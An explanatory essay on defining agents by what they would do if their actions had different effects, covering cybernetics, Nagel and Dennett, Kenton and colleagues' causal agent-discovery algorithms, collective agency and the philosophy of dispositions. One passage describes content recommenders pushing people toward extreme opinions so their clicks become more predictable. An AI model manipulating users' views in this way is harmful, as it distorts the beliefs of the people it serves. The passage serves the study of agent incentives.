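# Defining Agents by What They Would Do, and Whether That Can Be Tested

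## What does it mean to define an agent by what it would do?

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that acts to bring about an outcome. People are the usual example, but economists apply the word to firms, some biologists to single cells, and computer scientists to programs. No single definition covers all these uses, but several definitions share the idea that to tell whether something is an agent, one has to know what it would do if its actions had different effects. This idea has a history in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback, which took shape in the 1940s), the philosophy of biology and the philosophy of mind.

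### The rock and the firm

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, explain the idea by comparing a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe with a firm that sets its price to maximize profit. The outcomes alone do not distinguish the two, since the rock stops the water as well as anything could and the firm's price earns as much profit as any price could. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would not change, and water would run past it. If customers cared more about price, and the firm learned of this, it would probably charge a different price.

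Suppose a firm makes each unit for c dollars, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. Profit is (p − c)(100 − p), which is greatest when p = 50 + c/2. This formula is the firm's *policy*, the rule by which a system's situation or inputs determine its action (possibly with some chance involved). If the unit cost rises from 20 to 30, the firm raises its price from 60 to 65, but its policy stays the same. Now suppose customers become twice as sensitive to price, so that they buy 100 − 2p units. At a cost of 20, the old policy still sets a price of 60, and the firm sells nothing. The best policy is now p = 25 + c/2, which gives a price of 35. A firm that switches to it changes its policy because its actions now have different effects.

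The readiness to switch is a *disposition*, a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition even when those conditions are absent, as salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. The firm has the *would-adapt disposition* if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. It can have this disposition through years of a steady market, when its price never moves and its conduct looks just like the rock's. "If customers cared more about price, the firm would charge less" is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would happen if something were different. One way to test a counterfactual is an *intervention*, which means deliberately changing one part of a system or its surroundings to see what else changes.

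Kenton and colleagues define agents by this disposition and build a formal causal definition on it. They criticise some rival definitions for relying only on actual behaviour. In 2018, for instance, Orseau and colleagues proposed that a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour more briefly by supposing that it serves an objective. The rock might count as an agent under this definition, since everything it does fits the objective of blocking the pipe.

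### Purpose as the correction of error

The cybernetic version of the idea came out of wartime engineering. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They then wrote a short essay on purpose in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs and left its internal structure aside. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its movement does not tend toward a final condition, even though people make clocks for a purpose and the hands move in an orderly way. A target-seeking torpedo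 behaves purposefully because it uses negative feedback. Its deviation from the target controls its steering, so when it veers to one side it turns to the other.

The underlying counterfactual is that if the target had been somewhere else, the torpedo would have steered somewhere else. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not word it that way, but their argument needed it. They mention a machine set to run into a lamp even though it cannot detect light. One can imagine a second machine that steers by the light. The two might follow the same path while the lamp stays still, and the difference would show only if someone moved it.

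A machine that uses feedback can still miss its goal. If it corrects too strongly, it overshoots, then overshoots further the other way. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum. When asked to drink, these patients swing the glass more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. They plainly have a purpose but fail to achieve it, which is awkward for any definition based on whether goals are reached.

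### One end by varied means

The biologist E. S. Russell observed, in rules reproduced in The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, that the end-state of goal-directed activity is more constant than the method of reaching it. The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel turned this observation into a definition, which they wanted to cover animals, organs and machines without mentioning minds or purposes. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states its two parts. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course.

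Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets out Nagel's own version. A system in a goal state G has parts whose condition affects whether it stays in G. Suppose one part changes enough to take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is directed toward G if the other parts in fact change in a way that keeps it in G, or at least tending toward G. The more such changes a system can absorb, the more goal-directed it is. Nagel's favourite example was the water in blood. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes how the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, together holding the level near 90 per cent. If the blood had contained more or less water, these organs would have worked at correspondingly different rates.

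Braithwaite's and Nagel's successors had another reason to rely on counterfactuals, which is that an animal can try to reach a goal and fail. If a dog shut in a cave paws at the door and nobody opens it, there is no success to observe by any path. One can still hold that the dog was trying to get out, because it would have gone out if the door had opened.

Some recent philosophers of biology, who treat organisms as agents, have kept plasticity and persistence and stated the counterfactuals explicitly. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, the cheetah would have too. An amoeba hunting paramecia shows the same pattern through a very different mechanism. Fulda then gives two general conditionals. If the goal had required different means, the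 system would have used them, and if the system had had a different goal, it would have used whatever means suited that goal.

The first conditional covers more than the example does. When the gazelle jumps left, the cheetah can follow its usual rule of turning toward the gazelle. If the chase crosses ice, the same turn would send the cheetah sliding wide, so it would need a response that the rule doesn't provide. Fulda's wording covers both situations because the goal requires other means in each, but a cheetah might cope with the first and be helpless in the second.

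### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett reached a related view in the philosophy of mind, first in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and more fully in *True Believers* (1981). The later essay distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first uses its physical make-up. The second uses its design, as when people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for. In the third, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way really has beliefs.

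Dennett raises the obvious objection that the lectern in the lecture room might believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put comes true every time. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing here, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and picked the beliefs and desires to match. The would-adapt definition also excludes the lectern, because the lectern would not follow if the centre of civilisation moved across town.

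Dennett's account uses counterfactuals in two places. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human movements from physics alone, including the finger motions a stockbroker makes to order 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians would still miss something if they did not see that countless other motions could have had the same effect on the market. Later in the essay, Dennett compares simple devices with systems that have many senses and many ways of acting. If someone put one of these richer systems in a changed environment, it would register the change and enter a new state that let it operate effectively there. This second counterfactual is close to the would-adapt disposition. Kenton and colleagues call their definition an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett.

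Predictive success alone, though, is a weak requirement. The physicists Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres assembled themselves into snakes. When a snake picked up a plastic bead as its head, it swam about, snatched loose spheres and sped up as it grew. It looked like a hungry predator, but established physics explains all of its behaviour. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses this case and concludes that fitting the intentional stance is necessary but not sufficient for having beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a reply by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, contains a stricter condition, that the goal must unify behaviour that physiology does not. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation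 covers exactly that range of behaviour. The swimming snakes seem to fail this condition, since a single physical account covers all their hunting.

### Disturbances and changed effects

An experimenter can check counterfactuals like these by varying either of two things. In a *disturbance test*, the experimenter pushes a quantity away from its usual value, for example by adding water to the blood or knocking a torpedo off course, and sees whether the system brings it back. In a *changed-effect test*, the experimenter changes what the system's actions bring about and sees whether its policy adapts. Doubling the customers' sensitivity to price is a changed-effect test of the firm, but raising its unit cost is not, because the old policy already covers that case.

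Even a marble in a bowl passes the first test. It rolls back to the bottom from whatever side one pushes it, though it has no policy that could change. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another, which the forces on the marble are not. Bedau answered with pendulums that meet this requirement, such as one that hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature and one that has a steel bob with a magnet underneath. Both return to rest when disturbed, but neither is any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. *Teleology* leaves open the option of accepting the marble as goal-directed to a very low degree. Bedau rejects this option because it would give a goal to almost everything that settles into an equilibrium.

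Real feedback systems can fail the second test as well. Suppose a torpedo's heading is off by x degrees, and at each step it adds a correction of −x/2 to its heading. An error of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, and the error keeps halving however far the torpedo is knocked off course. If the steering cables are crossed, so that each correction has the opposite effect, the same policy turns an error of 8 into 12, then 18, then 27. A system with the would-adapt disposition would come to apply +x/2 instead, and the error would halve again. A torpedo with a fixed policy steers away from the target, much as an existing thermostat, in an example from Kenton and colleagues, goes wrong when its heater starts to cool the room. A disturbance changes the system's state but not the link between its actions and their effects. Recovery therefore shows that the policy suits the present link, but it is not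 evidence that anything would revise the policy if the link were different.

A system can also pass the changed-effect test without passing the disturbance test. For example, a firm that prints its catalogue once a year cannot correct a bad price in March, but it may use everything it has learned about its customers in next year's catalogue.

Some psychologists already treat a changed-effect test as a mark of goal-directed action in animals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reports that Anthony Dickinson counts an animal's action as goal-directed only if the animal can learn that a reward now depends on a different action. Okasha finds this too strict, arguing that an animal could act from something like beliefs and desires without being capable of that kind of causal learning. If Okasha is right, failing the test does not show that a creature has no goals, and the would-adapt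 definition covers fewer cases than the everyday notion of acting for a goal.

### Many dispositions, many changes

One difficulty with defining agents in this way is that the same behaviour fits many dispositions. Tugby uses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat might have gone for a mouse or for a bird, and it would crouch in the same way in either case. Interventions can rule out some of the possibilities. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth over the day. Light varies together with other things that matter to the plankton, such as oxygen in Wright's account and probably the danger from predators in Okasha's, so observers cannot tell from their depth in the wild which of these they are tracking. Experiments with artificial light can separate them,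 and the main cue is the light. But an intervention eliminates only the hypotheses that predict a different result under that intervention, and there will always be others that fit all the results so far. Okasha concludes that behaviour leaves goals so open that it is better to look inside the system for a representation of the goal.

The other difficulty is that someone has to choose which changes count, since nothing adapts to every change. The firm in Kenton and colleagues' example adjusts to new customers provided it hears about them, and Nagel's range of tolerable disturbances has no natural cut-off. Someone also has to choose what the system includes. A rock on its own never adapts, but a rock together with a plumber who would fetch a bigger one for a wider pipe does. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded something similar in 1943 with the words "may be interpreted", which they admitted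 were vague. Dennett holds that people are free to take up the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. Similarly, one could say that once somebody has chosen the system and the changes, whether the system would adapt is no longer up to that person. That still leaves open whether anything besides the observer's interests favours one choice over another.

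## How does the causal definition find an agent?

Kenton and colleagues pair their definition with an experimental procedure. Someone first chooses the variables that describe a system. An experimenter then changes some of them and records how the others respond. Two algorithms turn the results into a diagram that marks which variables are decisions, what those decisions aim at, and which of them belong to the same agent.

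### Variables and mechanisms

The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse sometimes slips to the other side. One of the outer squares holds cheese. The causal model has three variables: the mouse's choice (D), its new position (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first directly changes the second, so one arrow runs from D to X and another from X to U.

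D, X and U take new values each time the mouse runs, and Kenton and colleagues call them *object-level variables*. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, represented by the probability p that the mouse lands where it chose to go. The mechanism of U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. A model with both kinds of variable is a *mechanised causal model*.

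Suppose the experimenter picks the mouse up in the middle of one run and puts it in the left-hand square. This changes X, but it is a *post-policy* intervention because the mouse has already chosen its policy and cannot adapt it. If the experimenter instead scatters sand on the ice and leaves it there for many runs, the mouse has time to learn that it slips less. This is a *mechanism intervention*, a lasting change in how one variable depends on others, and it is *pre-policy* because the mouse settles on a policy afterwards. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in the third post of the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, give the example of Mr Jones, who runs a sprinkler to keep the grass green. He cannot adapt his watering policy to something that happens to the grass after he has chosen that policy, but if someone resows the lawn with a grass that needs less water, he can learn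 to water less.

In any single run, the mouse chooses before it finds out about the cheese, so the cheese's usual location can affect the mouse's policy only through earlier runs. Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm (a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards) to show how this produces an arrow between mechanisms. With two rounds, the reward rule affects the first reward, which affects the policy in the second round. Leaving the first round's choice and reward out of the diagram produces a direct arrow from the reward rule to the later policy. The two rounds' versions of each mechanism are then merged. Observing the merged policy means looking at round two, and changing the merged reward rule means changing it in both rounds. With a slower learner, the experimenter waits until the policy stops changing and then estimates it from many further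 runs (strictly, infinitely many).

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms do not affect one another. For example, altitudes differ from country to country, but the same physical law relates altitude to air temperature in all of them. A policy that changes when the ice or the cheese changes violates this assumption, and Kenton and colleagues use such violations to look for agents.

### What an informed mouse would do

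Suppose that the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there, so it succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A mouse that chooses left succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change chooses left.

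Changing the ice can have the same effect. If the mouse has only a one-in-four chance of landing where it chose, it should aim away from the cheese.

| Probability of landing where it chose (p) | Probability that the cheese is on the right (q) | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
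| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In general, choosing right beats choosing left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the original setting. The best choice therefore changes only if exactly one of p and q crosses one half. If the experimenter moved q from 0.9 to 0.6, right would still be better, by 0.55 to 0.45, and a perfectly informed mouse would keep its policy. It would also keep its policy if p and q both crossed one half, as in the last row of the table. An unchanged policy in either experiment would not be evidence that the mouse lacks the would-adapt disposition.

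The first algorithm avoids this problem by testing the variables in pairs. It holds all the other variables fixed, varies the first of the pair and checks whether the second responds. It draws an arrow if any variation at any setting of the others produces a response. Because the others are held fixed, the arrow stands for a direct influence. For the mouse, the algorithm finds arrows from the ice and from the cheese's location to the policy. In the discussion below a summary that Kenton and colleagues posted, Kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That estimate reflects only the number of pairs. If the experimenter also has to try every setting of the other variables, the work can double with each extra two-valued variable.

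### Ends and means

The mouse responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese, but presumably it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means by cutting a variable off from its effects. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese with the same probability wherever it lands, and lets it learn this, its position no longer affects whether it eats. A mouse that wants only cheese then stops responding to changes in the ice, while one that also liked the right-hand square for its own sake would keep responding. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's location.

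Another cut, between the choice and its effects, shows whether the policy responds because of those effects. Imagine a toy mouse with an iron nose, and a magnet under whichever side usually has the cheese. When the experimenter moves the cheese and the magnet to the left, the toy turns left, just as a real mouse would. Now suppose the experimenter carries each mouse to a random square regardless of what it chose. The real mouse has no reason to change its choice when the cheese moves, but the toy still turns toward the magnet.

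An arrow from one variable's mechanism to another's is a *terminal edge* if it survives when the experimenter cuts off the first variable's effects but disappears when the experimenter cuts off the second variable's effects. The second algorithm uses these edges to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if one runs out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or in a chain, belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the only terminal edge runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, so the choice is a decision and getting the cheese is its utility. The rock in the pipe has no decisions, because its size doesn't respond to any other mechanism.

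The same tools can show what a system is trying to influence. Content recommenders can push people toward extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing them. An ordinary diagram of decisions and utilities seemed to confirm that this was safe. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model's predictions would change, and the recommender would learn a different policy. The mechanised diagram includes this path from people's reactions to the policy, which the ordinary diagram omits.

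### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions.

1. If one links each decision to the utilities of its own agent that it affects, every connected cluster contains one whole agent and nothing else, with at least one decision and one utility.
2. Every agent responds optimally to every combination of mechanism interventions, given the other agents' policies.
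3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, according to a fixed order of preference.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges running into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes by any deterministic rule.

According to the theorem, if a system is a game that satisfies these assumptions, the algorithms return exactly its decisions, its utilities, its causal arrows and its division into agents. The mouse example shows how the proof works. The experimenter first uses the fifth assumption to remove all chance, so that the mouse always lands where it chose and the cheese is always on the right. The mouse responds optimally, so it chooses to go right. The experimenter then puts the cheese always on the left, and the mouse switches, which reveals the arrow from the cheese's location to the policy. Finally, the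 experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, so that all policies do equally well. By the third assumption, the mouse then sticks to one policy wherever the cheese is, and the algorithm labels the arrow terminal.

The theorem starts from a system that already has agents with utilities, and shows that the experiments identify them. It does not show that whatever passes the tests deserves to be called an agent, because the fourth assumption simply rules out false positives. Kenton and colleagues also state weaker conditions under which the algorithms still find a decision but may wrongly label other things as decisions. Under these conditions, the list of variables must include the decision's utility or a variable between the decision and its utility, and this variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. Interventions that change the best policy must also be available,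 and the agent must be able to respond to them.

A real mouse is unlikely to always respond optimally. Suppose the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and the chance of landing where the mouse chose falls from 0.55 to 0.45. The best choice flips from right to left, but the success rate of choosing right falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. A mouse would need hundreds of runs to notice such a small difference, and an experimenter who could make only changes of this size might give up before the mouse adapted. Ties can cause the opposite error, because a bored mouse might change its habits once its choice stops mattering. If these changes coincided with movements of the cheese, the algorithm would detect a response where there should be none and would fail to classify the mouse's choice as a decision.

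The power to set any mechanism is just as hard to get. For the firm that sets a price, the experimenter would have to be able to give customers any demand curve and make sure that the firm found out. This is easiest in a software simulation, where experiments are cheap. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the algorithm as discovering agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions", a qualification missing from the 2022 abstract. Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote in the discussion of the summary by Kenton and colleagues that the work's main value is conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". On this view, the procedure makes the would-adapt disposition precise by describing an ideal experiment. That is useful, but it leaves open how much a real, limited experiment can establish.

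### Two agents counted as one

The first assumption fails when two agents want the same thing, which is common. Kenton and colleagues consider a game in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it cannot see. The person acts twice, and the robot acts twice after watching the person. Both try to satisfy the person's preferences, so they share one utility. The first algorithm draws the arrows between mechanisms correctly. But terminal edges run from the mechanism of the shared utility to the policies behind all four decisions, so the second algorithm puts the decisions in one connected group and assigns them to a single agent.

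The mistake matters because the merged diagram shows the person and the robot as one agent, even though the person knows something that the robot has to work out from the person's actions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might use facts about memory to tell such agents apart.

Another kind of game breaks the same assumption and causes the algorithm to miss an agent. Suppose a town sets a parking fine because it wants clear streets. The fine affects drivers' costs, and drivers' choices affect the streets. The fine helps the town only because drivers change their policy in response to the town's, but under the second assumption each agent takes the others' policies as given. In a game with this structure, the algorithm labels the decision and utility of the first player, here the town, as ordinary chance variables.

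It sometimes makes sense to treat several agents as one, as people do when they say that a country wants something. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, work out when this is correct by comparing a detailed model of the members with a simpler model in which the group is a single agent. The group is a collective agent if both models predict the same results when someone intervenes.

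Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and the citizens cared about their own country's pollution and the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as an agent with preferences of its own. They compared their predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When countries took the median vote, the errors were 88.6 per cent smaller than the baseline's. Under the more elaborate Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting system, they were 95 per cent smaller. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country, they were 9.3 per cent larger. The simulation is deliberately simple, but in it the voting rule largely determines whether a country behaves like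 one agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues also change the definition of an individual agent. In their version, a utility is a function of the variables and has no node of its own in the diagram. Their example is two people who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If the model had a separate utility variable for each person, the two variables would be logically connected, and causal arrows cannot represent that kind of connection. A policy belongs to an agent with a certain utility if it responds rationally to that utility in every setting of the other mechanisms. The person and the robot can each meet this condition with the same utility, so sharing a goal does not by itself make them one agent. The standard of rationality can also vary, so a policy need not always be a best response.

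Under the new definition, even the rock counts as an agent, one that is indifferent to everything, because every policy is equally good when utility never varies. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of the parts behind its decision ever responds to a change in the other mechanisms. The proof requires that the simpler model of the group keep all the information on which the group's decision depends, and that every intervention in it correspond to one in the detailed model of the parts. Under those conditions, describing a heap of rocks as a dam does not give it the would-adapt disposition.

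### What counts as a mechanism?

This method depends on sorting variables into object-level ones and mechanisms. In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary, the researcher Ryan Carey questioned whether anyone could do this for a physical system. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have right answers, and concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to identify them.

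Everitt replied that repeated play is a natural way to sort the variables, as it is for the bandit algorithm. People would have evolved different spinal reflexes under other conditions, so in Everitt's view a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. Everitt distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves, and admitted to having only half-developed thoughts about them. This account attributes agency to the reflex only when evolution is included in the system, because the reflex itself would not adapt.

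In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take the objection further, although Everitt and MacDermott also worked on the original definition. The paper describes a mouse that sees where the cheese is, moves, and either gets the cheese or misses it. A modeller can draw this with three ordinary variables, or draw essentially the same causal model with some variables labelled as mechanisms. The algorithms find an agent only in the second drawing.

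The same problem arises with the firm that sets a price. Suppose customers buy 100 − sp units at price p, where s measures how sensitive they are to price, and each unit costs c to make. The best price is 50/s + c/2. If s is a mechanism, a firm that responds to a change in s from 1 to 2 has changed its policy from 50 + c/2 to 25 + c/2. But if s is one of the firm's inputs, the firm has followed the single policy 50/s + c/2 all along and has not adapted. Repeated play helps somewhat, since one can reserve the word "mechanism" for whatever stays the same over many rounds, but someone still has to decide how long a round is.

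MacDermott and colleagues offer an alternative measure that requires no mechanisms. It scores a system by how much better one can predict its actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that moves toward visible cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. They have computed the measure for policies in a small simulated world. But it depends only on what the system does in its usual surroundings, so a toy that a magnet always pulls toward the cheese would also score 0.69. They acknowledge that the measure might not hold in new conditions, and suggest that applying it under interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones. This would restore part of what the would-adapt definition was meant to capture.

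### Degrees of adaptation

The algorithms give a yes-or-no answer, but adaptation varies in speed, quality and breadth. In the post about Mr Jones, MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring its speed by making mechanism interventions on different timescales. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. They connect this with Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. The result of a test can depend on the timescale. If the mouse needs thirty runs to learn where the cheese is and the experimenter moves it every ten, the mouse may seem no more adaptive than the rock.

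Researchers can measure how well a system adapts by its *regret*, the difference between the best policy's performance and its own. When the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that keeps going right succeeds with probability 0.30, while the best policy succeeds with probability 0.70, so the mouse's regret is 0.40. A mouse that learns to go left on 80 per cent of its runs succeeds with probability 0.62 and has a regret of 0.08. A system may adapt to some changes but not others, so researchers often use its worst regret over a set of changes.

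A system can have low regret without adapting. If both the ice and the cheese reverse, the mouse that keeps going right has no regret. A mouse that chooses at random succeeds half the time in every row of the table, so its regret is never more than 0.20, which is half the worst-case regret of the mouse that always goes right. Neither mouse adapts. An experimenter therefore has to check whether the policy changed as well as how well the system did.

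The same caution applies to the *time horizon* of an AI system, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as the highest task difficulty at which the system succeeds about half the time. This tracks agency by performance alone, without reference to goals or beliefs. A system could have a long time horizon because its fixed policy already covers the tasks, or because it works out a new approach when its actions stop having their usual effects.

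MacDermott and colleagues call a system robust if it adapts to many changes in its environment, and retargetable if it adapts to many changes in its goal. A satellite navigation system is highly retargetable because it can direct a driver to almost any address, but it may do badly when a road closes and nobody updates its map.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds a graded definition on the one by Kenton and colleagues. A system has "functional agency" if it acts toward an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts to maintain its performance when that relation changes. The second requirement is new, because Kenton and colleagues define agents without referring to what goes on inside them. Miehling and colleagues grade adaptation by how it happens. An autonomous car adapts *contextually*, by driving differently in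 different conditions. A robotic gripper with a finger that has become less responsive can adapt *parametrically*, by updating the numbers that define its policy. People can adapt *reflectively*, by replacing one way of learning with another.

Miehling and colleagues put language models in the contextual group, because a model can use what has happened in a conversation without changing its internal parameters. Suppose a model finds that a command no longer works and switches to another. Its policy has stayed the same if the policy is defined as the rule that maps the whole conversation to the next output. If the policy is instead the rule that maps the latest request to an output, it has changed, and the model has adapted to a new effect of its actions.

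## Is "it would adapt" the same as being disposed to adapt?

The claim that a system would adapt if its actions had different effects is similar to the claim that it is disposed to adapt, but one can be true without the other. Philosophers once equated dispositions of all kinds with counterfactuals, until a family of counterexamples persuaded most of them that the two can differ. Similar counterexamples arise for agents.

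### The simple conditional analysis

David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, uses the name *simple conditional analysis* for the old view that something is disposed at a time to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. On this view, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed the view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006).

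The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims. The first is that anything with the disposition would respond. If it is false, something can have the disposition and still fail a test for it. The second is that anything that would respond has the disposition. If it is false, something can pass the test without having the disposition. An experimenter who changes the effects of a system's actions needs the first claim to conclude that a system that doesn't adapt is not an agent, and the second to conclude that a system that adapts is one.

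In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin attacked both claims with an imaginary machine, the *electro-fink*. Hájek quotes Martin's description in *Minkish dispositions*. The machine is connected to a dead wire, detects when a conductor touches it, and makes it live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but while nothing touches it, it is dead and seems to lack the disposition to conduct. On a "reverse cycle", the machine makes a live wire dead whenever a conductor touches it. This wire seems to have the disposition but would not conduct. A *fink* is anything that gives or removes a disposition at the moment of the test.

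Lewis points out that many responses take time, so the machine can prevent one without working instantly, which would take magic. A live wire must conduct at least briefly before the machine acts, but a current has to flow for a while to electrocute someone, and a fast circuit breaker can cut it off before then. Adaptation is usually slower still. A mouse may need dozens of runs to learn that the cheese has moved, so anything that could remove or supply its ability to learn would have plenty of time to act during the test.

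A *mask* stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Packing material inside a glass cup keeps the cup from breaking, but the glass is as brittle as before. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk 2010) discusses a more realistic example, a pile of uranium with boron rods in it. The rods prevent a runaway reaction but leave the uranium's own make-up intact. A *mimic* makes a thing respond as if it had a disposition it lacks. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A person who hates styrofoam hears it, comes over and tears the dish apart.

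| Case | Has the disposition? | Would respond? | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead wire with an electro-fink | No | Yes | Whatever would respond has the disposition |
| Live wire with an electro-fink on reverse cycle | Yes | No | Whatever has the disposition would respond |
| Glass cup with packing (mask) | Yes | No | Whatever has the disposition would respond |
| Styrofoam dish near its hater (mimic) | No | Yes | Whatever would respond has the disposition |

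Hájek argues that in ordinary cases too, something can have a disposition even though the matching "would" statement is false. Suppose a fragile glass has a 90 per cent chance of breaking if someone strikes it, and it survives a blow. The glass was fragile, but it is false that it would break if someone struck it. Another fragile glass might have one strong spot, so whether it would break depends on where the blow lands. Both problems also apply to agents. A mouse that learns by trial and error may have a run of bad luck and never discover that the cheese has moved. And "if its actions had different effects" doesn't specify which effects, just as "if someone struck it" doesn't specify where.

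The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman try to avoid all these problems by counting cases. In their view, something has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the fully specified situations in which the stimulus occurs. A mouse could then be disposed to adapt even if it would fail after some changes. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, there are infinitely many such situations, and it is hard to say what a proportion of them means or how much weight each should get.

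### Lewis's repair

The second column of the table rests on intuitions that some philosophers reject. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, but not disposed to break when struck. Hájek similarly thinks that the dead wire is disposed to conduct when a conductor touches it, because a thing's surroundings help determine its dispositions. On his view, a match in a kitchen is disposed to light, but an exact copy in a vacuum is not.

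Lewis disagrees. He imagines a sorcerer who likes one glass from a production line and will instantly cast a spell to make it tough if anything ever strikes it. Until then, the glass is exactly like the others from the line. Lewis holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so if the other glasses are fragile, this one is too. Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility involve a figure like the sorcerer, who stands by and may never need to act.

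Lewis therefore looks for the disposition in the thing itself. A property is *intrinsic* if whether a thing has it depends only on the thing itself, not on its surroundings. In Lewis's reformed analysis, slightly simplified, something is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause it to give r. B is the disposition's *causal basis*. For a live wire, B might be the presence of free electrons.

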